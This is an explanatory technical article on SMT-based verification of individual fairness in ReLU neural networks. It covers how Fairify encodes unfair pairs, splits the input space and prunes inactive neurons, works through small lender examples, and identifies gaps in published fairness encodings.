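# Whether SMT-based verification of individual fairness in neural networks carries over to other specifications

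## Neural networks, specifications and satisfiability

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove that a trained network meets a stated requirement on every input in some range, including inputs nobody has tried. *Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022) applies it to fairness. The paper's tool, also called Fairify, takes a network that classifies people, for instance as good or bad credit risks, and searches for two people who differ only in something like race or sex and get different decisions. It does this with an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that decides whether a formula combining logic and arithmetic has a solution. If the solver establishes that no such pair exists, the network is fair in that sense. Little of this method is specific to fairness, which raises the question of whether it works for other requirements.

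### ReLU networks

A neural network computes its output layer by layer. Each neuron multiplies the values of the neurons before it by fixed weights, adds the results together with a constant (the bias), and puts the sum through an activation function. The networks in question here use the rectified linear unit, ReLU(s) = max(0, s), which leaves a positive sum as it is and replaces a negative one with zero. A neuron with a positive sum is active; otherwise it is inactive. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, write the rule for a whole layer as

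Vᵢ = ReLU(Wᵢ Vᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢ)

where Vᵢ is the list of values in layer i, Wᵢ the table of weights, Bᵢ the list of biases, and ReLU acts on each entry separately. The last layer often omits the ReLU. Training fixes the weights and biases, so by the time anyone verifies the network they are plain numbers and only the inputs vary.

If we fix which neurons are active, the ReLUs drop out of the calculation, because an active neuron passes on its sum unchanged and an inactive one contributes zero. Only multiplication by constants and addition remain, and a series of these steps can be combined into a single step of the same kind. For each fixed pattern of active and inactive neurons, the network is therefore a linear function of its inputs (strictly an affine one, since it may add a constant).

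Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, prove this layer by layer. The sums in the first layer are linear in the input, so requiring a first-layer neuron to be active or inactive is one linear inequality. Where those inequalities hold, the first layer's outputs are linear too, which makes the sums in the second layer linear, and so on through the last layer. The same argument shows that the inputs producing a given pattern are exactly those that satisfy a list of linear inequalities, one per neuron. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) also notes that such a set is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points.

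The worked example has two inputs, x and y, and two hidden layers of three neurons each. The six neurons allow 64 patterns of active and inactive neurons, but only seven occur. Where y > x > 0, for instance, the first two neurons of each layer are active, the third is inactive, and the output is −x. Several patterns can lead to the same output formula, so the output follows only three formulas over the whole plane (0, −x and −y). A verifier can handle each pattern easily, but the number of conceivable patterns doubles with every added neuron.

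### From a claim about all inputs to a search for one

Nobody can write down mathematically what it means to recognise a cat. In *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, Albarghouthi (2021) concludes that proving a network fully correct is unrealistic for such tasks, and that verification has to be limited to particular properties that people can state. One of the book's examples is that a robot controller must never choose "right" when there is an obstacle on the right.

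A specification has two parts, a set of allowed inputs (the precondition P) and a requirement on the outputs (the postcondition Q). With f for the network, the claim reads: for every input x, if P(x) holds then Q(f(x)) holds. The inputs are usually infinite in number, so checking them in turn is hopeless. But the claim fails exactly when at least one x satisfies P while its output violates Q. As Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, describe it, verifiers therefore look for an x such that

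P(x) and not Q(f(x))

This is the counterexample query. It has three possible verdicts:

- SAT (satisfiable): the solver found a solution, and the solution is a counterexample to the specification.
- UNSAT (unsatisfiable): no solution exists, so the specification holds for every allowed input.
- UNKNOWN: the time ran out before the solver could decide.

A small network shows how a solver can verify a claim about infinitely many inputs by checking a few cases. The network has one input x, two hidden neurons computing ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and an output y that is their sum. The specification is that y is at most 1 whenever x lies between −1 and 1, so the solver searches for an x in that range with y > 1. If only the first neuron is active, y equals x, and y > 1 contradicts x ≤ 1. If only the second is active, y equals −x, and y > 1 contradicts x ≥ −1. If neither is active, x and y are both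 zero. Both cannot be active, because x and −x cannot both be positive. None of the four cases has a solution, so the solver returns UNSAT and the specification holds for every x between −1 and 1. If the specification instead required y ≤ 0.9, the first case would have solutions. The solver might return x = 0.95, and running the network once on that input would confirm the violation.

Verifiers share a standard language for such queries, VNN-LIB. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version, in which a query consists of conditions on inputs and outputs with no "for all" in them. The person writing the specification therefore has to negate the property themselves, a burden that Cordeiro and colleagues list among the language's defects. For example, to verify that "the image keeps the label 7", they must write that "some other label scores at least as high",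 spelled out label by label. A mistake in the negation can produce a valid proof of the wrong statement.

### What an SMT solver does

Albarghouthi encodes the network for an SMT solver by turning each ReLU neuron with sum s into two conditional statements: if s > 0 the output equals s, and if s ≤ 0 the output equals 0. The size of the resulting formula grows only in proportion to the size of the network. An SMT solver combines two programs, one that searches through logical cases and one that does arithmetic. The first treats each inequality as a true-or-false label and searches for labels that make the formula true. The second, typically a version of the simplex method from linear programming, checks whether the chosen inequalities can hold at the same time. For example, the first program may label both "x ≤ 0" and "x ≥ 10" true, but no number satisfies both, so the solver rules out that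 combination and tries another. The solver returns SAT, with numbers that satisfy the formula, if a combination passes the arithmetic check, and UNSAT if no combinations are left.

The arithmetic check is fast, but n ReLU neurons can force the solver through 2ⁿ cases. The aircraft collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues verified had 300 ReLU neurons each, and 2³⁰⁰ has 91 digits. They report that general solvers with a naive encoding run into this growth in practice. *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2017) describes the formula as straightforward to write but hard to solve. Much of the work on verifiers since then has been on avoiding case splits. A neuron that is inactive on every input under consideration needs no split, and Fairify relies heavily on this.

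### Soundness, completeness and testing

A verifier is sound if it never reports that a false specification is proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always decides whether a specification holds. Neither property is worth much alone. For example, a program that answers UNKNOWN to everything is sound. Completeness also does not limit how long the decision takes, so a complete verifier with a one-hour limit can still answer UNKNOWN most of the time. Katz and colleagues show that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential running time in the worst case.

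Verifiers often give up completeness to gain speed. *Verifying Individual Fairness in Machine Learning Models* (John, Vijaykeerthy and Saha, 2020) does so for classifiers simpler than neural networks. A verifier of this kind may let a whole-number attribute such as age take fractional values, which makes the problem easier but enlarges the set of allowed inputs. If the larger set contains no violation, neither does the real one, so a proof of fairness remains valid. But if the verifier finds a violation that needs an applicant aged 41.5 when the data record only whole years, it has to discard that violation and keep looking, possibly for ever.

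The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), held annually since 2020, compares verifiers on common sets of networks and specifications under fixed time limits. Under the 2026 rules (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*), a correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150 points, and UNKNOWN scores zero.

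Testing gives a different kind of assurance, because it leaves the inputs between the sampled points unchecked. Engineers had tested the collision-avoidance system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues point out that this cannot rule out faults in a network whose inputs vary continuously.

*Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) presents Themis, the comparable testing tool for fairness. Themis generates random applicants, changes an attribute such as race, and counts how often the decision changes. After a minimum number of samples, it stops once the margin of error is small enough. The margin is z·√(p(1−p)/r), where p is the share of sampled applicants whose decision changed, r is the number of samples and z is a constant set by the desired confidence. If 50 decisions in 1,000 change, the estimate at 95 percent confidence is 5 percent, give or take 1.4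 points. A bank may find that more useful than a SAT verdict, which produces one unfair pair but does not show how common such pairs are. But if none of the 1,000 decisions change, p is zero and so is the calculated margin, even though unfair pairs, which only an UNSAT verdict can rule out, may still exist among the applicants Themis never generated.

### Individual fairness

*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) introduced to this literature the idea that similar people should get similar treatment. It assumes a task-specific measure of distance between people, such as the difference in creditworthiness between two loan applicants. The classifier gives each person a probability for each outcome, and fairness requires that the probabilities of two people differ by no more than the distance between them. In the simplest version, if two applicants are at distance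 0.1, their chances of getting a loan may differ by at most 10 percentage points.

The weakness is the distance, which someone has to supply. Dwork and colleagues call its availability one of the most challenging aspects of their framework. They imagine a regulator imposing it or a civil rights organisation proposing it.

Galhotra and colleagues use a narrower version of individual fairness that needs no similarity metric. Under their definition, software is fair with respect to race if any two individuals who differ only in race get the same output. Race is the protected attribute here, meaning an input that should not change the decision. John and colleagues show that this definition is a special case of a broader rule, similar to Dwork's, that sets a separate tolerance for each attribute. In the special case, the tolerance is unlimited for the protected attribute and zero for the others.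 Group fairness, by contrast, compares averages, so a bank satisfies it by lending to a random 30 percent of one group and to the 30 percent with the most savings in another.

The narrow version of individual fairness is easy to state exactly, as a solver requires, but it doesn't cover two applicants who differ in both race and postcode. A network that never receives race as an input satisfies it automatically, even if the network uses postcode as a proxy for race. Dwork and colleagues wanted their distance to catch such proxies.

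Individual fairness is a worst-case requirement, so a single violation refutes it and the search for a counterexample applies directly. It is more awkward to express than the robot controller's specification above, because a violation consists of two people and two decisions rather than a single input.

### The question in four parts

Biswas and Rajan write a violation of individual fairness as a formula, divide the input space into boxes, remove neurons that stay inactive throughout a box, and give the remaining network to an existing solver with a time limit. Whether this approach carries over to other specifications depends on four conditions, some of which can hold without the others.

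1. Does the formula transfer? Some requirements need less than a comparison of two people, and others may not fit into a query of this kind at all.
2. Do the steps that shrink the problem transfer? Removing a neuron depends on the network and on how small the box is, and a different specification may come with much larger boxes.
3. Does the search scale? The largest of the 25 networks in the Fairify experiments had 318 neurons.
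4. Does the verdict mean as much? UNSAT is a statement about a formula, and its value depends on how well the formula matches both the network that people actually run and the requirement they had in mind.

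## Writing individual fairness as a satisfiability problem

The counterexample query for individual fairness has to describe two people and the network's decision about each. Biswas and Rajan build it by joining a few simple conditions with "and". A network with a single hidden neuron is enough to show how the conditions work and where they can fail.

### The formula, part by part

Suppose a lender's network has two inputs: a credit score x between 0 and 10, and a protected attribute p that is 0 or 1 depending on the applicant's group. Its output is

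y = ReLU(x + 2p − 5) − 1

and a positive y means approval. Members of group 1 get two extra points inside the neuron. As a result, the lender approves members of group 0 with scores above 6 and members of group 1 with scores above 4. Two applicants with x = 5 get outputs of −1 and 1 if they belong to different groups, so the network is unfair.

Under the basic definition that Biswas and Rajan use, a network is individually fair if no two people in the input domain meet all three of these conditions:

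1. They have the same value for every unprotected attribute.
2. They differ in at least one protected attribute.
3. The network gives them different decisions.

The query states these conditions as arithmetic, with a prime (′) marking everything that belongs to the second person. For the lender it reads:

- Input bounds: 0 ≤ x ≤ 10, 0 ≤ x′ ≤ 10, and p and p′ are each 0 or 1
- Equal unprotected attributes: x = x′
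- Different protected attributes: p ≠ p′
- Two copies of the network: y = ReLU(x + 2p − 5) − 1 and y′ = ReLU(x′ + 2p′ − 5) − 1
- Opposite decisions: (y < 0 and y′ > 0) or (y > 0 and y′ < 0)

The lender wants both people to get the same decision, and the last line negates this. A solution is therefore an unfair pair, and UNSAT means that no such pair exists.

Each copy has one ReLU neuron, which is either active or inactive, so the solver has four cases to check. The order of the two people doesn't matter, so we can assume the first belongs to group 0 and the second to group 1.

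| Neuron for group 0 | Neuron for group 1 | Scores | Outputs y and y′ | Opposite decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| inactive | inactive | x ≤ 3 | −1 and −1 | never |
| inactive | active | 3 < x ≤ 5 | −1 and x − 4 | if x > 4 |
| active | inactive | none (x > 5 and x ≤ 3) | – | never |
| active | active | x > 5 | x − 6 and x − 4 | if x < 6 |

The unfair scores are those strictly between 4 and 6. The solver returns SAT if it finds any one of them, such as x = 5.

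### Why the network appears twice

A robustness check usually starts from one fixed input, such as a particular image, and tests whether a small change alters the label. The label of the fixed input is known in advance, so one copy of the network is enough. In the fairness query, neither person is fixed, so both decisions depend on values the solver must find, and each decision needs its own set of network equations.

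The second copy makes the query harder to solve, because with n hidden neurons in each copy, the solver may have to check 4ⁿ activation cases instead of 2ⁿ. It also caused a problem when Biswas and Rajan tried to run their queries on existing neural network verifiers through a common framework called DNNV, because those verifiers accepted only queries with a single network input.

One way round this is to merge the copies into one larger network. Huang, Hong and Yu (2025), in *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models*, do so in PyFair, a tool that searches for the same kind of unfair pair. The merged network takes the unprotected attributes once and the protected attributes twice. For the lender its inputs are p, x and p′, and its first layer has two neurons:

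- ReLU(2p + x + 0p′ − 5)
- ReLU(0p + x + 2p′ − 5)

In general, if W_P holds the first-layer weights on protected attributes and W_N those on unprotected ones, the merged first layer has the weight table

[ W_P  W_N  0 ]
[ 0  W_N  W_P ]

Every later layer contains two copies of the original weights, with zeros wherever a neuron in one copy would feed into the other. A final step outputs 1 if the two decisions differ and 0 otherwise. Huang and colleagues prove that the merged network outputs 1 on some allowed input exactly when the original network has an unfair pair.

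If the two copies of the network share their unprotected inputs, the condition x = x′ is unnecessary. For a network with 13 inputs, one of them protected, the combined network has 14 inputs, whereas separate copies would need 26 input variables and 12 equations between them. But the combined network still has twice as many hidden neurons as the original, and the hidden neurons force the case splits.

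### From probabilities to signs

Many classifiers end with a sigmoid function, which turns the last neuron's value y into a number between 0 and 1:

Sig(y) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ʸ)

The exponential in the sigmoid is awkward for a solver that handles linear arithmetic. Biswas and Rajan remove it by computing a weakest precondition, the least demanding condition at an earlier point in a calculation that guarantees a given condition at the end. They compute the weakest precondition just before the sigmoid for two people to get different decisions.

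Suppose the classifier approves when Sig(y) > 1/2. This means that 1 + e⁻ʸ < 2, so e⁻ʸ < 1, which holds exactly when y > 0. Two decisions therefore differ when one output is positive and the other is not, so the query doesn't need the sigmoid. Biswas and Rajan write this as opposite signs, with y < 0 and y′ > 0 or the reverse.

The reduction depends on the cut-off. A lender that approves only above 0.8 has to compare y with ln(0.8/0.2), about 1.39, not zero. In the example, the unfair scores then run from about 5.39 to 7.39, and the lender refuses both applicants with x = 5. Checking the sign of y would prove or refute fairness for a cut-off of 0.5, which this lender does not use.

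The reduced condition also considers only the decision. Two applicants with x = 8 get outputs of 2 and 4, which the sigmoid turns into 0.88 and 0.98. The lender approves both, so the pair counts as fair, even if the lender charges a higher interest rate to people with lower probabilities. For networks whose output is a number, *Efficient Counterexample-Guided Fairness Verification and Repair of Neural Networks* suggests a different condition, |f(x) − f(x′)| > δ, where δ is the largest difference the user will accept.

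Some classifiers have one output neuron per class and end with a softmax function, which divides each e^yᵢ by the sum of all of them so that the results add up to 1. The class with the largest yᵢ also has the largest probability, so it is again enough to compare the values before the function. For two classes with outputs y₀ and y₁, Biswas and Rajan use the condition

(if y₀ > y₁ then y₀′ < y₁′) and (if y₀ < y₁ then y₀′ > y₁′)

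In words, whichever class wins for the first person has to lose for the second.

### Relaxed and targeted fairness

The basic definition compares only people who match exactly on every unprotected attribute. Biswas and Rajan therefore also define ε-fairness, in which each unprotected attribute i may differ by up to a tolerance εᵢ:

|xᵢ − xᵢ′| ≤ εᵢ

The other two conditions stay the same. For instance, two people of different races might count as similar if their ages are within five years of each other. This requirement is stricter because the solver can choose from more pairs. In the example with ε = 1, a refused applicant from group 0 with a score of 3.5 and an approved applicant from group 1 with a score of 4.5 now violate fairness. Under the basic definition, no unfair pair included anyone with a score of 3.5. A network that is ε-fair is also fair under the basic definition, since exact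 matches are among the allowed pairs. However, even a network that ignores p can fail to be ε-fair where its decision changes from refusal to approval.

A tolerance makes sense for age or income but not for a category stored as a code. If occupation runs from 0 to 9, codes 3 and 4 may be unrelated jobs, yet with ε = 1 they would count as similar. One of the relaxed queries in the Fairify experiments avoids this problem by letting marital status differ freely between two similar people.

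Targeted fairness limits the basic comparison to part of the population. The user sets lower and upper limits, lᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ uᵢ, for each attribute, and these replace the original input bounds for both people. Biswas and Rajan give the example of a lender interested in people who work in sales for more than 50 hours a week and have at least a high-school education. The example network satisfies targeted fairness for scores from 7 to 10, where it approves everyone, and for scores from 0 to 3, where it refuses everyone.

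Biswas and Rajan describe a target as a set of arbitrary linear constraints, but they write it as separate limits on each attribute, which can only describe a box. "The loan is at most three times the applicant's income" is linear but doesn't fit that form, because it relates two attributes. An SMT solver would still accept it as an extra constraint in the query.

### Gaps in the encoding

The formula differs from the definition in a few small ways that can change the verdict. One is that it requires one output to be negative and the other positive, so it excludes every pair in which one output is exactly zero. In the example, this happens at x = 4, where the outputs are −1 and 0, and at x = 6, where they are 0 and 2. The lender approves only positive outputs, so it refuses both applicants at x = 4, and there is no violation to miss. At x = 6 it refuses one applicant and approves the other,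 and the formula misses this violation. If the lender also approved outputs of zero, the formula would instead miss a violation at x = 4.

The omission is harmless here because the solver can find other violations between 4 and 6. With whole-number scores it can lead to a false proof. Suppose group 1 gets one extra point instead of two, so that y = ReLU(x + p − 5) − 1. The only unfair whole-number score is 6, with outputs 0 and 1, and the solver returns UNSAT. Trained weights rarely add up to exactly zero, so this is probably uncommon in practice. It is also easy to repair by writing refusal as y ≤ 0:

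(y ≤ 0 and y′ > 0) or (y > 0 and y′ ≤ 0)

The softmax condition has the opposite fault: it can produce a false alarm rather than a false proof. When y₀ = y₁ for the first person, neither "if" applies, so the condition is true whatever the network outputs for the second person. Consider a network that ignores p and has outputs y₀ = 6 and y₁ = x. At x = 6 both people get the same outputs, but the formula is satisfied and the solver can report them as an unfair pair. Running the network on the pair would expose the error.

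A more serious discrepancy appears when there are several protected attributes. The basic definition requires the two people to differ in at least one of them, but the formula in the Fairify paper joins the inequalities for all protected attributes with "and", so the two people must differ in every one. The two versions are the same when there is one protected attribute, and Biswas and Rajan verified each protected attribute separately, so the discrepancy should not affect their results.

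The printed formula would miss many violations if it were used for race and sex together, because it would compare only people who differ in both. The census data in the Fairify experiments have five codes for race and two for sex, which gives ten groups and 45 pairs of groups. Only 20 of those pairs differ in both attributes. The solver would never check the other 25, such as men and women of the same race, or women of two different races.

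A modified version of the lender's network shows that this can produce a false proof. It has a second protected attribute q, also 0 or 1, and awards the two extra points only to people for whom p and q differ:

y = ReLU(x + 2|p − q| − 5) − 1

Two more neurons can compute |p − q| as ReLU(p − q) + ReLU(q − p). Changing both attributes at once leaves |p − q| unchanged, so the printed formula has no solution and the solver returns UNSAT, even though changing p alone at x = 5 changes the decision.

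There are two ways to close this gap. Huang and colleagues join the inequalities with "or", as the definition requires. Biswas and Rajan instead verify each attribute separately while holding the others equal. If changing race alone never alters a decision, and neither does changing sex alone, then changing both cannot alter it either. This argument works only if the input with just one of the two changed is also allowed, which is always the case when the input domain is a box.

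Fayyazi and colleagues, whose tool FaVeR verifies and repairs networks, make a different mistake in the same place. Their text requires at least one protected attribute to differ. Their formula labels each protected attribute true if it is equal for the two people, and its last condition requires at least one true label, so at least one attribute must be equal. With one protected attribute and no tolerance, the two people would be identical, and every network would pass. FaVeR repairs networks using the unfair pairs it finds, so the software presumably uses the intended condition.

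Even a correct SAT verdict can be misread. Biswas and Rajan present one pair from the census data as two people who differ only in race, but the pair differs in the ninth of 13 values. In the dataset's usual column order, which the other values fit, race is eighth and sex is ninth. If that order applies, the pair is evidence of unfairness by sex, and whether the network is unfair by race remains unknown.

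Testing an encoding on networks known to be fair or unfair can catch several of these mistakes. Huang and colleagues make a network fair by setting all weights on the protected inputs to zero, so those inputs cannot influence the decision. An encoding that returns SAT on such a network is wrong, and the softmax condition can fail this test. Unfair networks are just as useful. The version with |p − q| should return SAT on them, but under the printed formula it does not.

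### Which people the formula allows

Biswas and Rajan take the input bounds from the training data. Weekly working hours in the census data, for example, run from 1 to 100. A proof therefore does not cover applicants outside those ranges.

Bounds on single attributes also allow people who could not exist. Huang and colleagues point out that whole-number attributes and categories need their own constraints. Many networks represent a category with one input per option, set to 1 for the option that applies and 0 for the rest. Without a constraint that exactly one of these inputs is 1, the solver may return an applicant who is both single and married. A pair that includes such an applicant satisfies the formula but is little evidence of how the network treats real people.

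Adding constraints can create the reverse problem by removing the comparison that matters. Cooper and Bousdira (2026), in *Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features*, warn that constraints between attributes can hide a decision's dependence on a protected one. If the data include family role and a constraint states that every husband is male, no valid pair of husbands differs in sex, so the fairness query is UNSAT for husbands whatever the network does. The network could approve all husbands and refuse all wives and still pass the check.

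Cooper and Bousdira propose judging a decision by its explanation instead. They call a decision fair if some minimal set of attribute values guarantees the decision and includes no protected attribute. This differs from requiring that no unfair pair exists. Choosing the constraints for Fairify's formula remains a trade-off, because loose bounds can produce violations between people who could not exist, while tight bounds can exclude every pair that would reveal real discrimination.

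### Which parts are specific to fairness

Much of the query describes the network and its inputs, and would be the same for any requirement.

| Part of the query | In the example | For another requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Input bounds | 0 ≤ x ≤ 10, p is 0 or 1 | stays, with different limits |
| Network equations | y = ReLU(x + 2p − 5) − 1 | stays |
| Second copy of the network | the same equation for y′ | needed only to compare two runs |
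| Relation between the two inputs | x = x′ and p ≠ p′ | specific to fairness |
| Condition on the outputs | opposite signs | replaced by the negation of the new requirement |

The reduction from sigmoid to sign is not specific to fairness either, since it works for any requirement about the final decision.

For example, the lender might require that the network approve everyone with a score of at least 7. The query becomes 7 ≤ x ≤ 10, p is 0 or 1, y = ReLU(x + 2p − 5) − 1, and y ≤ 0. It involves one person and one copy of the network, so there is one neuron, which is either active or inactive. The neuron cannot be inactive, because x + 2p − 5 is at least 2. If it is active, y is at least 1, which contradicts y ≤ 0. The solver returns UNSAT, so the requirement holds for both groups.

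## Splitting the input space and removing inactive neurons

The two-copy query for a whole network is usually too hard for a solver. Biswas and Rajan gave Z3, an SMT solver, 30 hours for each of their 25 networks, and it decided only one. Fairify therefore shrinks the problem in three steps. It divides the input space into cells, removes neurons that provably stay inactive throughout a cell, and, if the solver still runs out of time, removes more neurons that only seem to stay inactive.

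### Dividing attributes into ranges

The user chooses a maximum size, MS, for the range of an attribute. Fairify divides any attribute with a longer range into

⌈(u − l) / MS⌉

shorter ones, where l and u are the attribute's lower and upper limits and the brackets mean rounding up. With MS = 10, weekly working hours from 1 to 100 give ten ranges: 1 to 10, 11 to 20 and so on. A cell takes one range from each attribute, so the number of cells is the product of the numbers of ranges.

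Biswas and Rajan used MS = 10 for the census data, which gave 16,000 cells. With MS = 100, they got 510 cells for data on a bank's marketing calls and 201 for German credit data. One of the census cells contains people aged 80 to 89 who work 51 to 60 hours a week. It restricts eight of the 13 attributes and leaves the other five, including race and sex, unrestricted. The total of 16,000 is consistent with splitting two attributes into ten ranges each, one into five, and five into two (10 × 10 × 5 × 2⁵).

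Each cell gets its own query, with the cell's limits as input bounds for both people. A SAT verdict in any cell refutes fairness for the whole network, and proving fairness requires UNSAT in every cell. If only some queries return UNSAT, the proof covers only the people in those cells. Fairify shuffles the cells before it starts, so that a run with a time limit reaches different parts of the input space. The queries don't depend on each other, so they can run on several computers at once.

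Age ranges such as 80 to 89 and 90 to 99 miss 89.5, which doesn't matter for census data because the ages are whole numbers. For a continuous input, such as a sensor reading, neighbouring ranges have to share an endpoint, or the proof won't cover the values between them.

Splitting alone did not help. When Biswas and Rajan ran the solver on the cells with the full network, they got the same verdicts as without splitting. Splitting helps with the next step, removing inactive neurons, because a neuron's sum varies less over a small cell and is more likely to keep the same sign.

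### Interval bounds

Fairify computes a lower and an upper limit for each neuron's weighted sum, one layer at a time. Suppose the neuron has bias b and receives values vⱼ, each between lⱼ and uⱼ, with weights wⱼ. Its limits are

U = Σ wⱼuⱼ (over wⱼ ≥ 0) + Σ wⱼlⱼ (over wⱼ < 0) + b

L = Σ wⱼlⱼ (over wⱼ ≥ 0) + Σ wⱼuⱼ (over wⱼ < 0) + b

A neuron's weighted sum takes its largest value, U, when every input with a positive weight is at its upper limit and every input with a negative weight is at its lower limit. Swapping these limits gives the smallest value, L. If U ≤ 0, the neuron is inactive everywhere in the cell, and Fairify removes it along with its connections. If L > 0, the neuron is always active, so Fairify keeps the sum and drops the ReLU. In both cases, the solver has one fewer case split.

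The lender's network from the previous section, y = ReLU(x + 2p − 5) − 1, has a single neuron. If we split the credit score x into three cells and let p be either 0 or 1, the limits are as follows.

| Scores | Limits of x + 2p − 5 | Neuron | Output y | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | −5 to 0 | always inactive | −1 | UNSAT |
| 3 to 7 | −2 to 4 | undecided | depends on the case | SAT |
| 7 to 10 | 2 to 7 | always active | x + 2p − 6 | UNSAT |

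Only the middle cell needs case splits, and it contains all the unfair pairs.

A cell without undecided neurons can still contain a violation. For scores from 5.5 to 7, the sum lies between 0.5 and 4, so the neuron is always active and y = x + 2p − 6. At x = 5.75 the outputs are −0.25 and 1.75, and the solver finds this unfair pair without splitting any cases. Pruning simplifies the network using only the weights and the cell's limits, and the solver then checks the requirement. The same simplified network would therefore work for any other requirement on the same cell.

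How well it works depends on the gap between the two limits:

U − L = Σ |wⱼ| (uⱼ − lⱼ)

In the lender's middle cell, the gap is 1 × 4 + 2 × 1 = 6. We can shrink the first term by splitting x into smaller intervals, but the protected attribute always adds 2. For any score strictly between 3 and 5, the neuron is inactive for group 0 and active for group 1, so no split of x makes it stable. The same problem occurs in fairness queries wherever the protected attribute switches a neuron on or off.

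Bounding deeper layers requires converting the limits of each neuron's sum into limits of its output, which for a ReLU means replacing negative limits with zero. Biswas and Rajan write sums and outputs with the same symbol, and they state that the bounds leave out the activation function. Following this description literally can produce wrong bounds. For example, a neuron whose sum lies between −5 and −1 outputs zero. If the next neuron has weight −1 and bias −0.5, the raw range gives it a sum between 0.5 and 4.5, and Fairify would treat it as always active, although its true sum is −0.5. An implementation avoids this error if it replaces negative limits with zero or removes each inactive neuron before computing the next layer.

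### A solver query for each neuron

If the interval bounds do not settle whether a neuron is inactive, Fairify gives the SMT solver a small query about that neuron alone. The solver looks for values of the preceding layer, within their computed limits, that make the neuron active. If it returns UNSAT, Fairify removes the neuron. The query contains no ReLUs and only one layer, so it is much easier than the fairness query. According to Biswas and Rajan, this check finds inactive neurons that the interval bounds miss.

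The query as described seems unable to prove a neuron inactive when its upper bound U is positive. The neuron's sum is linear in the preceding layer's values, and the query restricts those values only by separate limits. U is therefore the exact maximum of the sum, reached when each value is at one of its limits. If U is positive, those values satisfy the query and the solver has to return SAT. The published pruning rates cannot confirm this, because they combine the results of the bound calculation and the solver query.

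The query could find more inactive neurons if it included the equations that connect the preceding neurons to a common input. Suppose two neurons compute a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(x + 1) for x between 0 and 10, and a third computes ReLU(a − b). The interval bounds are 0 to 10 for a, 1 to 11 for b and −11 to 9 for a − b, although a − b is always −1. Given only these bounds, a solver can choose a = 10 and b = 1, which no x produces. With the equations a = x and b = x + 1 added, it would prove the third neuron inactive. The query could also find more inactive neurons if it replaced negative limits with zero and the interval step did not, but correcting the interval step would take less computation.

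The per-neuron queries also take time. Biswas and Rajan report that pruning adds at most 10 seconds for any network, but their averages suggest it adds more for the larger ones. On a census network with 221 neurons, a cell took about 242 seconds, of which the final solver runs account for 201. In *FairQuant*, Kim, Wang and Wang tried Fairify on networks with 2,000 to 10,000 hidden neurons, using a computer with 4 GB of memory and a 30-minute limit. Fairify ran out of time or memory before it finished pruning. They do not report how much of this was due to the per-neuron queries.

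Their own tool, FairQuant, recovers some of the lost connections between neurons without a solver. It uses symbolic intervals, which keep a neuron's limits as formulas in the inputs for as long as possible. Their example is a hiring network whose inputs are an interview score s from 1 to 5, years of experience e from 0 to 5, and gender. For women it computes

h₁ = ReLU(2s + 1.2e)

h₂ = ReLU(−0.2s + 0.4e)

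o = 0.2h₁ − h₂

and a positive o is a favourable decision. Ordinary intervals put h₁ between 2 and 16 and h₂ between 0 and 1.8, so o lies between −1.4 and 3.2. The lower figure combines the smallest h₁, which requires no experience, with the largest h₂, which requires five years of it. Symbolic intervals give −0.2 to 2.64. The −0.2 is exact, since a woman with a score of 1 and five years' experience gets that output.

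### Splitting when the specification compares two inputs

Fairify puts both people in a pair in the same cell, so its proofs cover only pairs that share a cell. Under the basic definition, splitting on unprotected attributes excludes no pairs, since two people with the same working hours, for example, always fall into the same range.

Protected attributes are different because splitting them can hide violations. If age is protected and a tool divides it into decades, it never compares a 25-year-old with a 60-year-old. The solver may then return UNSAT for every cell even though the network treats the two differently. In the lender's network, dividing p into one range for group 0 and another for group 1 leaves no cell with members of both groups. The condition p ≠ p′ then has no solution, so the solver returns UNSAT for every cell, whatever the network computes. SAT verdicts remain valid, because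 any pair the solver finds is a real counterexample.

*Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks* (Urban, Christakis and colleagues, 2019) prevents this by requiring every cell to contain all possible values of the protected inputs. It shows that the network is then fair exactly when it is fair in each cell separately. The paper's tool, Libra, therefore divides only the unprotected inputs.

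The condition is sufficient if the cells are boxes, as they are in both tools, but it would not be for irregular cells. For example, one cell could contain a group 0 applicant with score 1 and a group 1 applicant with score 2, while another contained a group 0 applicant with score 2 and a group 1 applicant with score 1. Each cell would include both groups, but neither would include two applicants with the same score. A safe rule for cells of any shape is that every pair the specification compares must lie together in at least one cell.

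Urban and colleagues illustrate their method with a network of four hidden neurons that decides on credit from the amount requested and the applicant's age, both scaled from 0 to 1. Because age is the protected input, Libra divides only the range of amounts. It stops dividing a cell when at most two neurons are undecided in it or the cell is 0.25 wide.

- **Amounts up to 0.5:** three neurons are always active, and the analysis proves this cell fair.
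- **Amounts from 0.5 to 0.75:** two neurons are always active. The analysis finds unfair treatment from 0.54 upwards.
- **Amounts above 0.75:** too many neurons remain undecided, so Libra sets the cell aside and reaches no conclusion about it.

Relaxed fairness also complicates splitting. With a tolerance of five years on age, a 29-year-old and a 31-year-old need to be in the same cell, but splitting age into decades separates them. Fairify's published algorithm avoids this by not splitting relaxed attributes, which makes the cells larger. Overlapping ranges would also work. If we extend 20–29 to 20–34, 30–39 to 30–44 and so on, any two ages up to five years apart share at least one range.

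The published algorithm makes no such exception for protected attributes and divides every attribute whose range is longer than MS, unless the query relaxes it. This probably did not affect the main results. In the census data, race and sex have too few codes to be divided. Age is a protected attribute in the bank and German data, but Kim and colleagues note that the age attribute supplied with Fairify has only two values. The software must differ from the published algorithm somewhere, because the printed loop never advances to the next range. Anyone who wants to use age in years as a protected attribute should check that the software does not divide it.

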